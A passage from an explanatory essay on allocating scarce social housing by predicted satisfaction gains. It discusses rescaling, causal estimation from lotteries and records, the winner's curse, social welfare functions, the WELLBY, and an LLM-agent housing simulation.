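Five allocations now tie for the highest total, 2, and three of them give a home to C. C's move from a comfortable flat to a slightly better one counts as much as A's move out of the shelter, because each is the largest improvement available to that household. The formula therefore counts each of C's points as much as four of A's. That would be correct only if C's small range of scores came entirely from how C uses the scale. It is much more likely that C has less to gain. Benjamin and colleagues make the same criticism of standardising each person's answers to a set of survey questions, because doing so mixes up differences in scale use with real differences between people.

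Rescaled scores also depend on homes that nobody will take. Suppose the council adds H3, a damp basement that every household would rate at 1. The lowest score is now 1 for everyone, so C's gain from either good home shrinks to 1/7. A and D would each gain 2/3 from H1, so the council could give H1 to either of them and H2 to B. But if A disliked the basement more and rated it 0, A's gain from H1 would shrink to 4/7 and the council would give H1 to D.

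The best defence of rescaling is that it gives each household roughly equal influence, much as voting does. It prevents someone who answers only 0 or 10 from outweighing people who give moderate answers. That may be a good reason to use it when residents choose a colour for the front doors. But when a council allocates homes, it usually wants people with more at stake to have more influence, and rescaling removes the information about how much each person has at stake.

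Sen suggested a more promising approach, which is to make only rough comparisons and see what they settle. In his example, Nero plays the fiddle while Rome burns, and we can conclude that the fire made things worse overall without knowing exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with other Romans' suffering. For the four households, assume that each point on a household's scale is worth the same to that household, but that a point may be worth more to one household than to another. Giving H1 to A and H2 to B has the highest total, or ties for it, as long as no household's point is worth more than twice another's. For C to displace A from H1, each of C's points would have to be worth more than four of A's. The council can therefore rule out C with some confidence, but it should look more closely at A and D before deciding who gets the flat.

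## Predicting how much each household would gain

The gain from a home always has to be estimated, because a survey next year can record household A's satisfaction with home H1 or without it, but not both.

Let Y(i, j) be household i's satisfaction a year from now if it gets home j, and Y(i, 0) its satisfaction on the same day if it gets neither home. The gain is

g(i, j) = Y(i, j) − Y(i, 0).

The four-household table uses each household's present score in place of Y(i, 0). This is convenient but can be badly wrong, because people tend to apply for help when things are going badly, and some would have recovered anyway. If A would have found a room through a friend and rated life at 5 within a year, the gain from H1 is 2 points instead of 4. A before-and-after survey would still show A rising from 3 to 7.

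Allegheny County's score estimates only what will happen to people who remain unhoused. Someone with a high score may be just as likely to end up in jail after getting a home, in which case housing them would not reduce the risk the county measures.

### What a lottery can measure

When a lottery decides who gets a home, the losers' average satisfaction estimates what the winners' would have been without one. Subtracting it from the winners' average gives an estimate of the average gain. This is why the TECHO charity's lottery was so informative. The calculation assumes that winners and losers are equally likely to answer the survey, and that one household's lottery result doesn't affect another's satisfaction.

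Some winners turn the offer down. If an offer raises winners' average satisfaction by 1.2 points and 60 per cent of them move, the average gain among those who move is 1.2/0.6, or 2 points, provided the offer does not affect those who decline it.

The best-known lottery of this kind is Moving to Opportunity. The US housing department wanted to know whether concentrated poverty itself harms people's mental health, work and schooling, and *Neighborhood Effects, Mental Illness and Criminal Behavior* describes how it recruited families from very poor neighbourhoods in five cities. According to *Families Flourish*, the programme randomly assigned each family to one of three groups. One group received counselling and rent vouchers they could use only in neighbourhoods where under 10 per cent of people were poor. Another received vouchers they could use anywhere, but no counselling. The control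 group stayed in traditional assisted housing. Comparing the two voucher groups shows the combined effect of the counselling and the location restriction, but not the separate effect of each.

Researchers followed up 3,273 adults 10 to 15 years later, according to *Exploring the Connection between Social Housing and Employment*. Jens Ludwig and colleagues found that moving to a less poor neighbourhood had improved the adults' subjective well-being but not their economic self-sufficiency. Predicted gains in income would therefore have given an allocator little reason to offer these families a move. Bond and Lang's objection to averages applies to the well-being result.

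A council can't use the experiment to predict what A would gain from H1. The control families already had assisted housing, while A is in a shelter, and comparing lottery winners with losers gives only the average gain. A researcher can make the comparison within a group, such as wheelchair users, but estimates from small groups are imprecise. If satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference between n winners and n losers is 2 × √(2/n). This is 0.09 points with 1,000 people on each side and 0.63 with 20, which is too large to distinguish a gain of one point from none.

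Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, also point out that experiments can take years, and argue that it would be unethical to deny housing to people in danger in order to run them. This ethical objection is strongest when a lottery passes over someone in urgent need, and much weaker when many similar applicants want the same few homes, because most of them will go without one whatever method the council uses.

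### Learning from past allocations

Most councils have no lottery but do have years of records. These are hard to learn from because officials and applicants had reasons for their choices, so the households that received each service may have differed from the start. In St. Louis, 14 per cent of households that received homelessness prevention, a one-off payment to keep them from losing their home, asked for help again within two years, compared with 43 per cent of households sent to emergency shelters. Most of that difference probably isn't due to the services, because prevention goes to people who still have somewhere to live.

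The usual remedy is to compare households that look alike in the records but received different services. This relies on unconfoundedness, the assumption that among households with the same recorded characteristics, the service each one received is unrelated to how it would have fared under any of the services. A caseworker violates this assumption if she gives the best places to people who seem to her determined to succeed and doesn't record that impression. Every kind of household must also have had some chance of getting each service. If no wheelchair user has ever had an upper-floor flat, the records contain no evidence of how D would fare in one.

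Tang and colleagues used past records from Los Angeles in this way. Their policy sets a deduction for each type of housing, based on the good it could do somebody else, and puts each person in the queue for the type with the highest predicted outcome after the deduction. Suppose a person has a predicted 80 per cent chance of leaving homelessness with a supported flat and 60 per cent with a temporary rent subsidy. If the deductions are 30 and 5 points, the flat scores 50 and the subsidy 55, so the person joins the queue for the subsidy even though the flat would be better for them. They estimate that the policy would improve the rate of exit from homelessness by 5.16 per cent, or around 500 more people a year.

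### Reassigning homeless households in St. Louis

The St. Louis figures come from *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes* (Kube, Das and Fowler, 2023), which used records of 13,940 households from 75 agencies. The records included 35 characteristics, such as income, age and previous residence. The outcome was whether a household asked for help again within two years of leaving the system. The city's telephone hotline logged every request, so a household counted as returning even if no service had room for it.

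Kube and colleagues estimated each household's probability of return under prevention, emergency shelter, rapid rehousing (short-term rental help) and transitional housing (up to two years of housing with intensive support). They used Bayesian Additive Regression Trees, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and gives a range of plausible values as well as a single prediction. A second program then reassigned the households that had entered each week to minimize expected returns, giving each household exactly one service and staying within the number of places that had been available.

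Over 166 weeks, 10,043 households entered and 2,765 of them returned. The model had predicted that 2,855 would return, or 2,611 under the best reassignment. The paper describes this as a reduction of 244 households, or 5.57 per cent, but the two figures have different baselines. The 244 is the drop from the model's own prediction, or 8.5 per cent. The 5.57 per cent is the drop from the number who actually returned, or 154 households. Comparing the two predictions is fairer because an error common to both cancels out.

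The near match between 2,855 and 2,765 is reassuring, but it tests the model only on the services that households received. The reassignment depends on the model's predictions for services they didn't receive, which no record can test. It helps that services went to eligible households in order of arrival during the study, because similar families may have received different services merely by arriving in different weeks. But Kube and colleagues warn that caseworkers' decisions may have biased the estimates.

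The reassignment lowered the predicted risk for 35 per cent of households and raised it for 21 per cent. To make room for others, the program moved some households from prevention to shelters. The households whose predicted risk rose were more often still in their own or rented homes and calling the hotline for the first time. They averaged 1.4 children, compared with 0.5 among those whose risk fell, and had more than twice the monthly income. Those whose risk fell were more often already homeless and more likely to report a disability. A parent facing eviction might find it hard to accept a place in a shelter on the grounds that another household would benefit more from help with rent.

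Kube and colleagues then forbade any reassignment that raised a household's predicted risk by more than 5 percentage points. Expected returns rose only slightly, from 2,611 to 2,644. About 17 per cent of households still did worse than under the original allocation, most of them by very little. Because the limit treats the original allocation as the standard of fairness, it protects households that were lucky in that allocation.

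In a later preprint, *Community- and Data-Driven Homelessness Prevention and Service Delivery*, Kube, Das and Fowler compared prevention with other services only for households that did not meet the federal definition of homelessness when they entered. Without this restriction, the model would estimate the effect of helping people keep a home when they had none. The 2023 analysis used a looser rule, under which people leaving hospital or jail could count as eligible, so part of its predicted improvement may come from such cases. Under the stricter rule, prevention lowered the risk of return by 7.8 percentage points compared with a shelter, about a quarter of the raw difference.

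The preprint also shows how uncertain these gains are. For households that could not use prevention, transitional housing lowered the risk of return by an average of 2 points compared with rapid rehousing, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a 12-point reduction to a 7-point increase. The researchers therefore worked with local partners on rules for whole groups. Households with several problems, such as addiction and disability, got priority for transitional housing, where their risk was 6.1 points lower. Families with children but without such a combination got priority for rapid rehousing, where their risk was 3.2 points lower. In simulations, these rules cut returns by about one percentage point. The rules are easy to explain to applicants. However, Kube and colleagues dropped mental illness from the definition of combined problems after seeing that people with it did relatively badly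 in transitional housing, so the rules need testing on households whose data did not help shape them.

### Why predicting satisfaction is not enough

Predicting how satisfied people are is far easier than predicting how much a home would change their satisfaction. Redenti's master's thesis at the University of Stirling, *The social-housing allocation problem in Scotland* (2019), proposes an allocator based on the easier kind of prediction. Applicants were refusing about 42 per cent of Scottish councils' offers, and Redenti hoped better matches would reduce this waste.

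The data came from the Scottish Household Survey for 2012 to 2017, which asked roughly a third of its respondents how satisfied they were with their house or flat. Redenti trained a decision tree to predict the answer from characteristics of the household and the home, such as the number of bedrooms per person. The system, which nobody had yet tried with a landlord, would then use a standard matching algorithm to assign homes to applicants so that their total predicted satisfaction was as high as possible.

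The thesis gives the tree's accuracy at telling satisfied from unsatisfied residents as 90 per cent in one passage and 94 per cent in another. Since about 90 per cent of respondents were satisfied, a program that always predicted "satisfied" would be right about 90 per cent of the time on a representative sample. On the full five-point scale, the tree was right 60.5 per cent of the time.

The tree predicts how satisfied a household would be in a home, so even a perfect score on this test would not make its prediction an estimate of how much the household would gain. People who would be content anywhere have high levels of satisfaction. This does no harm if every applicant gets a home, because subtracting each household's satisfaction without one would change every allocation's total by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. With four households and two homes, it matters a great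 deal, because choosing the highest sum of predicted scores, or the highest mean among people who get a home, would house C instead of A.

The predictions also come from comparing different people in different homes. Suppose older tenants rate any home at 8 and younger tenants rate any home at 6. If 80 per cent of bungalow tenants are older and 80 per cent of flat tenants are younger, bungalows average 7.6 and flats 6.4. A model that ignored age would predict that moving to a bungalow adds 1.2 points, even though it adds nothing for anyone. Including age would fix this case, but surveys don't record everything that makes people easy to please. Residents who hate a home also tend to leave if they can, so surveys mostly reach the people it suits.

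One of the strongest associations Redenti reports has this weakness. Among people satisfied with the size of their home, 95 per cent were satisfied with the home overall, compared with 64 per cent of the rest. Cramped rooms surely make people unhappy, but a cheerful person may also give high ratings on both questions. The figures therefore can't show how many of the dissatisfied would become satisfied if they had another bedroom.

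### Serving the worst-off or those who gain most

Even with good estimates of every gain, the council has to decide whether to house the people who are worst off or the people a home would help most.

| Household | Score without a new home | Gain from H1 | Gain from H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0 |

D and A start lowest. A council that serves them first gives H1 to D and H2 to A, because D uses a wheelchair and H2 has no lift. Together they gain 5 points. A and B gain most, so a council that looks only at gains gives them H1 and H2, for a total of 8 points, and leaves D at 2. A gets a home either way, so the dispute is over whether the council should give up 3 points of total gain to help D instead of B.

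In practice the two aims may conflict less than this. In St. Louis, the households that the reassignment helped were more often the ones already homeless. The aims conflicted more in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, a 2022 study of cash transfers by Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to poor households in rural Kenya, in villages that researchers had chosen at random. Using data on 4,749 eligible households in treated and untreated villages, Haushofer and colleagues predicted how poor each household would be without the money and how much the money would help it. They based these predictions on 16 simple characteristics, such as household size.

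They then compared the poorer half with the half that would benefit most, two groups that partly overlap. Consumption per person was 45 per cent lower in the poorer half, but the transfer raised household consumption by 64 per cent more in the half that benefited most. Larger households gained more from the same sum, perhaps because they could spare someone to start a business.

Whether the extra gain justifies passing over poorer people depends on how averse the planner is to inequality. Haushofer and colleagues express this aversion as the value the planner places on a gamble with an even chance of winning 100 dollars or nothing. A planner who cares only about the total values the gamble at 50 dollars, and one who cares more about the poor values it at less. The planner would choose the poorer half over the other half only if she valued the gamble at about 36 to 38 dollars or less, depending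 on whether she looked at consumption, assets or income. In the journal version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that selecting on poverty alone is unattractive in this setting unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive.

This is a strong result about cash, but it may not carry over to housing. Households with more workers and better opportunities can invest cash more profitably, but a household can benefit from a dry bedroom without either. In Kenya, the conflict disappeared for an index of food security, on which the poorer half gained as much as the half predicted to gain most. Food seems more like shelter than a business investment does, although the index partly reflects consumption per person, which makes gains look smaller in large households.

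Serving those who gain most can also reward people for advantages they already have. In Kenya, widows' households and those with few working-age adults gained less from the money. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that such households may need another kind of help, or help for longer. D may also need another kind of help, since the small gain from H1 shows that the flat solves only part of the problem. The council might do more for D by fitting a lift in D's present building, but it would not learn this by ranking households on their gains from the two vacant homes.

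The breadth of a council's objective also affects how much it could achieve by selecting the households that would gain most. *Cash versus Kind* (2021) compared cash with a child nutrition programme in Rwanda and found groups that did better with one or the other. These groups differed from one outcome to the next, so even very precise targeting would add little to broad measures of welfare. In Kenya, by contrast, households that gained in consumption also tended to gain in assets and income. If housing resembles the Rwandan case, careful selection could raise satisfaction with the home considerably, but life satisfaction much less.

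### How predictions change what people value

Officials may see predictions before they have decided what they are trying to achieve. An experiment based on the St. Louis data tested whether this matters. People recruited online chose which of two households should get transitional housing and which should go to a shelter. In the last part, they saw only each household's predicted risk of returning to homelessness with each service.

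Among 179 people who received no instructions about whom to favour, 94 consistently chose the household with the better predicted outcome in transitional housing, 67 consistently chose the one at greater risk in a shelter, and 18 did neither. Having seen predictions earlier affected the split, with almost two-thirds of those who had seen them favouring better outcomes, compared with about one-third of those who had not.

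The participants were members of the public, and experienced caseworkers may be harder to sway. The experiment also couldn't fully distinguish people who wanted the best final outcome from people who wanted the largest gain. Still, it suggests that if a council gives its staff predictions merely as information, their priorities may shift without anyone deciding that they should. A written rule about need and benefit, agreed before staff see any scores, would make such a shift easier to notice.

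### Why the largest predicted gains are usually too large

Suppose 100 households would each gain exactly 2 points from a vacant home, and a model estimates each gain with a random error whose standard deviation is 1 point. The highest of the 100 estimates will average about 4.5 points. If the household with that estimate gets the home, it will gain 2 points instead of the predicted 4.5. The estimates are right on average, but choosing the highest one favors households whose gains the model overestimated. Economists call this the winner's curse.

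True gains usually differ, so a high estimate is partly real. If the gains and the errors both follow bell curves, the best guess at the true gain is

average gain + r × (estimate − average gain),

where r is the variance of true gains divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. With an average gain of 2 and standard deviations of 1 for both, r is 0.5, and an estimate of 4 points to a true gain of 3.

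This correction lowers the council's expectations, but it can change the order of households only if some estimates are more uncertain than others. Suppose one household has an estimated gain of 4 points with an error of 1 point, and another has an estimated gain of 3.5 points with an error of half a point, because the records contain many more households like it. Their corrected gains are 3 and 3.2, so the second household should get the home. Without the correction, the allocator would tend to favour unusual households, for which it has the least data, whenever the model overestimated their gains.

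When Haushofer and colleagues used ordinary regression to choose whom to help, the predicted effect on the chosen group's consumption was more than double the actual effect. A machine-learning method designed to estimate differences in gains made much more accurate predictions and found a group that did benefit more. They could check these predictions because villages had been chosen at random for treatment, so they could compare treated and untreated households within each selected group.

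Kube and colleagues had no such comparison, and the winner's curse probably inflates their result. They followed good practice in predicting each household's risks without using that household's own outcome. But they used the same predictions to choose the assignments and to count the expected returns, so the program was more likely to pick a service when the model had underestimated the risk of a return under it. The true reduction in returns may therefore be smaller than 244, even if the predictions are not biased for or against any service.

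## Combining everyone's scores into one objective

Once a council has decided whose scores count and how far it can compare them, it still has to combine them into one number for each allocation. Economists call a formula that does this a social welfare function. The formulas below include all four households, even the two that get no home, and s(i) is household i's satisfaction score after the homes are let.

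### Four formulas for the same table

The simplest formula is the sum:

W = s(1) + s(2) + … + s(n).

Leximin, which starts with the worst-off household and works upwards, has no such formula. A simpler rule, maximin, considers only the lowest score. The two rules can give different results when no allocation can help the worst-off household. If H1 had a step at the door and did nothing for D, D's score would stay at 2 in all twelve allocations, so maximin would rank them equally. Leximin would then compare the next-lowest scores and give the homes to A and B.

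The product multiplies the scores:

W = s(1) × s(2) × … × s(n).

Doubling any household's score doubles the product. Raising D's score from 2 to 4 in H1 therefore counts as much as raising B's from 4 to 8 in H2, although B gains twice as many points.

All three rules belong to, or lie at the edge of, a family that the economist Anthony Atkinson used in 1970 to study incomes. Its single parameter, ε, measures inequality aversion:

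W = the sum of s(i)^(1 − ε)/(1 − ε), or the sum of ln s(i) if ε = 1.

When ε is 0, the objective is the plain sum of the scores. When ε is 1, it ranks allocations in the same order as the product of the scores, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. As ε grows, the ranking approaches leximin's. A very small gain to someone with score s has a weight of s^(−ε). If ε is 1, a small gain at a score of 2 therefore counts four times as much as the same gain at 8, and if ε is 2, it counts sixteen times as much.

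When ε is 2, the formula is the sum of −1/s(i). Raising D's score from 2 to 4 then adds 0.25 to the sum, and raising B's from 4 to 8 adds 0.125, so D's two-point gain counts twice as much as B's four-point gain.

| Allocation | Scores of A, B, C, D | Sum | Lowest score | Product | Sum of −1/score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 to A, H2 to B | 7, 8, 7, 2 | 24 | 2 | 784 | −0.91 |
| H1 to D, H2 to B | 3, 8, 7, 4 | 22 | 3 | 672 | −0.85 |
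| H1 to D, H2 to A | 6, 4, 7, 4 | 21 | 4 | 672 | −0.81 |

Maximizing either the sum or the product houses A and B. Leximin and the formula with ε = 2 both give H1 to D and H2 to A. The formula's result switches between these two allocations when ε is about 1.28. No value of ε makes it best to give H1 to D and H2 to B, because that leaves A in the shelter with a score of 3.

The product and every other member of the family except the plain sum also depend on where the scale starts. If one household would answer 0 whatever happened, every allocation would have a product of 0. Adding 1 to every score might fix this, but with ε at 1.5 it changes who gets the homes, from D and A to A and B. A survey cannot show whether its scale should run from 0 to 10 or from 1 to 11. The sum and leximin choose the same allocation on either scale.

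In return, the product is less sensitive to errors in the scale of one household's scores. If each of D's points stood for twice as much satisfaction as anyone else's, correcting this by doubling D's scores would double the product for every allocation and leave the ranking unchanged. Bargaining theorists often multiply gains instead of final scores, but that doesn't help here because, with two homes for four households, at least one household always gains nothing and the product of the gains is always zero.

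### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

John Harsanyi, whose filter for antisocial preferences came up earlier, published the best-known argument for adding up in 1955. It has three premises:

- Each person ranks risky prospects consistently. This means that we can give every outcome a number, called its utility for that person, such that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.
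- The public body ranks risky prospects consistently in the same sense.
- If everybody affected is indifferent between two prospects, the public body is indifferent too.

Harsanyi proved that the public body's utility must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant:

W = a(1) × U(1) + a(2) × U(2) + … + a(n) × U(n) + constant.

The theorem does not make the weights equal. That takes a further assumption of impartiality, and units that mean the same for everyone.

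A coin toss shows why the premises exclude the product. Suppose the scores are utilities. Under plan P, two households both score 8 if the coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails. Under plan Q, the coin decides which household scores 8 and which scores 2. Each household has an even chance of 8 or 2 under either plan, so neither prefers one plan to the other. The expected total is 10 under both plans, but the expected product is 34 under P and 16 under Q. A council that maximised the expected product would therefore prefer P, even though both households are indifferent.

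Someone who values equality may reply that P is better because under P neither household ends up worse off than the other. This person rejects the premise about indifference, which seems harmless before one considers an example like this.

The economist Peter Diamond challenged the premise about the public body in 1967. Suppose two identical households want the same flat, and it would be equally good for either to have it. A council that is consistent in Harsanyi's sense must then regard tossing a coin as no better than simply picking either household. Most people think the coin toss is fairer. A council that accepts Diamond's point can still use the sum and draw lots whenever two allocations tie, but its reason for drawing lots would have to come from outside the theorem.

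Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected, more damagingly, that the theorem may have nothing to do with amounts of satisfaction. Harsanyi's utilities are numbers that describe how people choose between gambles. Suppose everyone would accept a certain score of 4 in place of an even chance of 2 or 8, although the gamble averages 5. The logarithm of the score would describe this choice, since ln 4 is halfway between ln 2 and ln 8. If all their choices follow that pattern, adding up utilities means adding up logarithms, which ranks allocations in the same order as multiplying the scores. If people were more cautious and would accept 3.2 in place of the same gamble, −1/score would fit their choices, and Harsanyi's sum would give H1 to D and H2 to A.

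The theorem therefore supports adding up satisfaction scores only if people are neutral about risks to their satisfaction. The philosopher John Broome has suggested a way to defend the link between utility and well-being. He argues that it is unclear what makes one gain twice as large as another, apart from how the two weigh against each other, and that choosing under risk is one way people do this weighing. This may be an adequate philosophical defense of the theorem, but it doesn't help a council whose scores come from a survey with no questions about gambles.

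### The case for giving low scores more weight

A simpler argument for the sum is that a point of satisfaction is worth the same whoever has it. This implies that many tiny gains can outweigh one large one. If repainting a stairwell would please 41 households by 0.05 points each, the total gain is 2.05, slightly more than D would gain by moving out of a flat without a lift. If ε is 2 and each household starts at 7, about 250 households would need to gain 0.05 points each to outweigh D's gain.

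Prioritarians, who follow the philosopher Derek Parfit, hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They would care just as much about how badly D's life is going if nobody else existed. Atkinson's family with ε above 0 fits this view because each household's contribution depends only on its own score.

Egalitarians think it bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. One egalitarian formula adds up the households' scores and subtracts a penalty. The penalty is k times the total of the gaps between every pair of households, divided by three, the number of other households each one can compare itself with. Suppose H1 has gone to D and the council is deciding whether to let H2 to B or leave it empty. Letting it gives 22 − 6k, and leaving it empty gives 18 − 4k. If k is above 2, a council following the formula would leave the flat empty and B's family overcrowded,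 even though this benefits nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Egalitarians can answer that equality is only one value among several, which amounts to keeping k small. Prioritarians avoid the problem because they count any gain to B as an improvement.

Prioritarians face a difficulty that Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve pointed out in 2009. Suppose the choice affects only A, who can have either a flat that would certainly bring A to 5 or one with an even chance of 8 or 3. If the scores measure how good each result is for A, the gamble is better on average, at 5.5. With ε at 2, the certain 5 has a value of −0.20 and the gamble about −0.23, so the official picks the safe flat. The official has overruled A's interest to give priority to the worse off, although no one else is involved. A prioritarian can reply that officials should be more careful with other people's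 lives than people need be with their own. That seems reasonable for a household leaving a shelter, but it is a different argument from giving priority to the worse off.

Leximin comes from John Rawls's idea that people who did not know what position they would occupy would protect themselves against the worst one. Rawls applied the idea to rights, opportunities and income, not to satisfaction. Harsanyi thought that such people would choose the option with the best expected outcome. With an equal chance of being any of the four households, their expected score would be 6 if the homes went to A and B, and 5.25 if the homes went to D and A.

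Leximin's main fault in allocating homes is that it puts no limit on what others must give up to help the worst-off person. Suppose H1 would raise D only from 2 to 2.1, a gain too small for any survey to detect. Leximin would still give H1 to D and H2 to A, and the total would fall from 24 to 19.1. With ε at 2, the homes would go to A and B. A moderate, finite ε seems easier to defend than either leximin or the plain sum, although these arguments don't determine its exact value.

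### The WELLBY, an official sum

British officials already have a way to add up life satisfaction. The UK government's *Green Book (2026)*, its guidance on judging proposals for public spending, defines a wellbeing year, or WELLBY, as the value of a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a 0–10 scale, for one year. For the monetary value, it refers officials to *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal supplementary Green Book guidance*, published in July 2021. That guidance recommends £13,000 per WELLBY, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices.

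The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* explains the range. Officials set the bottom to fit the value they already put on a year of life in good health, and took the top from research on what people would pay for a change in life satisfaction. They also chose a linear conversion, so two points are worth twice as much as one.

If each of the four households counts as one person, giving the homes to A and B produces 8 points a year, or £104,000. Giving them to D and A produces 5 points, or £65,000. D's rise from 2 to 4 is worth £26,000, the same as somebody else's rise from 8 to 10. The wellbeing guidance acknowledges that studies of this kind usually assume that a rise from 3 to 4 is worth as much as one from 7 to 8, and that a one-point change is worth the same to everybody.

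WELLBYs add up over time as well as over people, so the length of the forecast matters. In the earlier example of fading satisfaction, A's gain from H1 falls from 4 points to 1.6, while D's stays at 2. If the fall comes after the first year, A's total gain would be larger after two years, at 5.6 points to D's 4. The totals would be equal after six years, at 12 points each, and D's would be larger after that.

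Poorer people do get extra weight in the Green Book, but only for money. Officials can multiply a group's financial gain by

(national median income/group's median income)^1.3,

after adjusting incomes for household size. A pound for a group on half the median income then counts as about £2.46. They must show the unweighted figures too. An illustration in the wellbeing guidance, about a youth employment programme, combines both methods. It multiplies a young person's extra income of £10,456 by a weight of 2.4, then adds £5,980 for a gain of 0.46 points in life satisfaction, with no weight at all.

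This is consistent if the income weight describes how much more satisfaction a poor person gets from a pound. A satisfaction score already includes that effect, so weighting it again would need a separate moral argument, such as the prioritarian one. Using 1.3 as the value of ε for satisfaction scores because it looks official would be a mistake. In the four-household example, it would change who gets the homes, since 1.3 is just above the point where they switch from A and B to D and A.

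The 2021 guidance contains no new advice on inequality, and it is still the current version as far as the public record shows. On 23 June 2026, an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, in the House of Commons whether she planned to update the guidance (Westminster Brief, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026). She announced no update but promised that a minister would meet MPs to discuss improving the Green Book.

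Officials use WELLBYs to compare proposals, such as funding a housing programme, not to choose tenants. The Green Book also states that no single measure of social value can settle whether a proposal is good value for money. Officials must also consider risks, effects they cannot price, and who gains and loses. An algorithm that allocated homes by maximising WELLBYs would use the government's calculation without the judgement the government requires.

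### A simulation of public housing with language-model applicants

Real councils can seldom try several formulas on the same applicants, but Ji, Li and colleagues (2024) did so in *SRAP-Agent*, using a simulation with 51 applicants and 28 homes. GPT-3.5, an early language model, played the applicants. Each had an income, a family and tastes, and could swap true or false information with the others before choosing a home.

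An applicant's satisfaction was the sum of the rating the model gave the home and a score for the home's features, such as a lift or the direction it faced. The feature scores came from a preset table, and the model weighted them by how much the applicant cared about each feature. The researchers added up all the applicants' satisfaction scores. They also counted reverse-ordered pairs, meaning pairs of applicants in which the larger family got the smaller home.

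| Policy | Total satisfaction | Reverse-ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Matching for total satisfaction alone | 485.9 | 511 |
| Queues tuned mainly for satisfaction | 427.6 | 221.5 |
| Queues tuned mainly for fairness | 425.1 | 193.5 |
| Single queue modelled on Singapore's | 420.1 | 223 |

Matching for satisfaction alone produced the highest total satisfaction and more than twice as many reverse-ordered pairs as any other policy in the table. Some of the roughly 12 per cent of total satisfaction that appears to be lost to fairness is lost to the use of queues instead, and the simulation does not separate the two effects. The matching program knew every applicant's rating of every home and could assign any home to anyone, while under the other policies applicants took turns to choose from the homes in their queue. Ji and colleagues call the matching result a theoretical upper bound for this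 reason.

Both tuned policies maximised a weighted mixture of seven measures, including living space, waiting time and the gap between poorer applicants and the rest. The "satisfaction" policy gave total satisfaction a weight of 10 and reverse-ordered pairs a weight of 5, and the "fairness" policy reversed those weights. It is not surprising, then, that their totals differed by only 2.5 points, much less than the margin of error of about 12 points on each. The queue modelled on Singapore's did almost as well without any tuning.

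The ratings are the weakest part. Ji and colleagues asked people to compare the models' decisions with human ones, and chose GPT-3.5 because the judges rated it about as rational as a person and GPT-4 as more rational. This is some evidence that the model chooses plausibly, but not that a tenant would be as satisfied with a home as it predicted. The pair count also has a problem, since a large family on a low income may prefer a small, cheap flat. The simulation illustrates how maximising a total can produce bad results on other things people care about, but a council should not use its figures to estimate how much total satisfaction a fairer allocation would give up.

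### Which formulas a computer can handle

A program can easily check all twelve allocations in the example. With 100 households and 50 homes, there are about 3 × 10^93 possible allocations, far too many to try one by one. Hosseini, Kumar and Roy (2024) note in *The Degree of Fairness in Efficient House Allocation* that when each household gets at most one home, a standard matching algorithm quickly finds the highest sum of scores without checking every allocation.

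The same algorithm works for the product and for any ε, as long as each household's satisfaction depends only on its own home. The program replaces every score s with ln s, or with −1/s, and maximises their sum. To make the lowest score as high as possible, it can pick a threshold, forbid any home that would leave a household below it, and check whether everyone who starts below the threshold can still get a home. If so, it raises the threshold and tries again. Computing time is therefore no reason for a council to prefer the sum to a formula that favours the worse off.

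Finding the best allocation can become harder when the objective also depends on comparisons between households. Hosseini and colleagues count a household as envious if it values someone else's home above its own. A program can quickly find an allocation with the fewest envious households among those with the highest total score. The same task is NP-complete among allocations that make the lowest score as high as possible, which means no known method is guaranteed to be fast on every large case. Maximizing the lowest score is also hard in this sense, even if envy is ignored, when each person can receive several goods, as in the distribution of food or equipment.

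Moving existing tenants adds another complication. In *Modelling and Improving Social Housing Markets*, a master's thesis written with the Amsterdam landlord Ymere, Maas (2020) looked for the allocation with the best average fit between households and homes that didn't require any tenant to accept a worse home than their current one. Fit depended on things like rent, rooms and accessibility. Maas's algorithm provably finds the best allocation, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In tests on invented data, simpler algorithms still did considerably better than a strategy meant to resemble landlords' current practice. A landlord can probably accept a good allocation that is not provably the best, especially since errors in the landlord's forecasts are likely to matter more than the difference between the two.

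### Who chooses the weights

Somebody has to pick ε, or whatever weights the formula uses, and an engineer will do it by default if nobody else does. One alternative is to infer the weights from a public body's past decisions. If officials relying only on the table gave H1 to D and H2 to A, they acted as if ε were at least 1.28. One decision sets only a limit on ε, but thousands can narrow the range.

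The economists Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight developed a method of this kind and applied it to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that gave money to poor families. They first estimated how much each household benefited, so that they could tell whether the programme favoured a group or sent money where it did the most good. PROGRESA gave priority to indigenous households, but these households also benefited more. The researchers found that the programme's choices implied a lower weight on a benefit to indigenous households than on an equal benefit to others.

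Inferring weights from past lettings is a valuable way to check a policy against what its authors say they value. But using the inferred weights in future would preserve old mistakes, because past lettings reflect political pressure, bad forecasts and staff shortages as well as values, and the method can't fully separate them.

A public body could instead ask the people affected. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, propose that participants report how much they dislike inequality as well as how much they want each good. In their main example, household i's value for an allocation is

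v(i) = s(i) − α(i) × shortfall(i) − β(i) × lead(i).

The shortfall is the total amount by which better-off households exceed household i, divided by the number of other households. The lead is calculated the same way for the households below it. Each household has its own α and β, which measure how much it minds being behind and being ahead. The designer maximises the sum of the v(i) instead of the sum of the s(i).

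Shirali and colleagues prove that the share of ordinary total satisfaction lost by doing this grows at most in proportion to people's aversion to inequality, however many people take part, but the loss to one individual can grow with the number of participants. Their theoretical analysis covers divisible goods and assumes that α and β are below 0.5.

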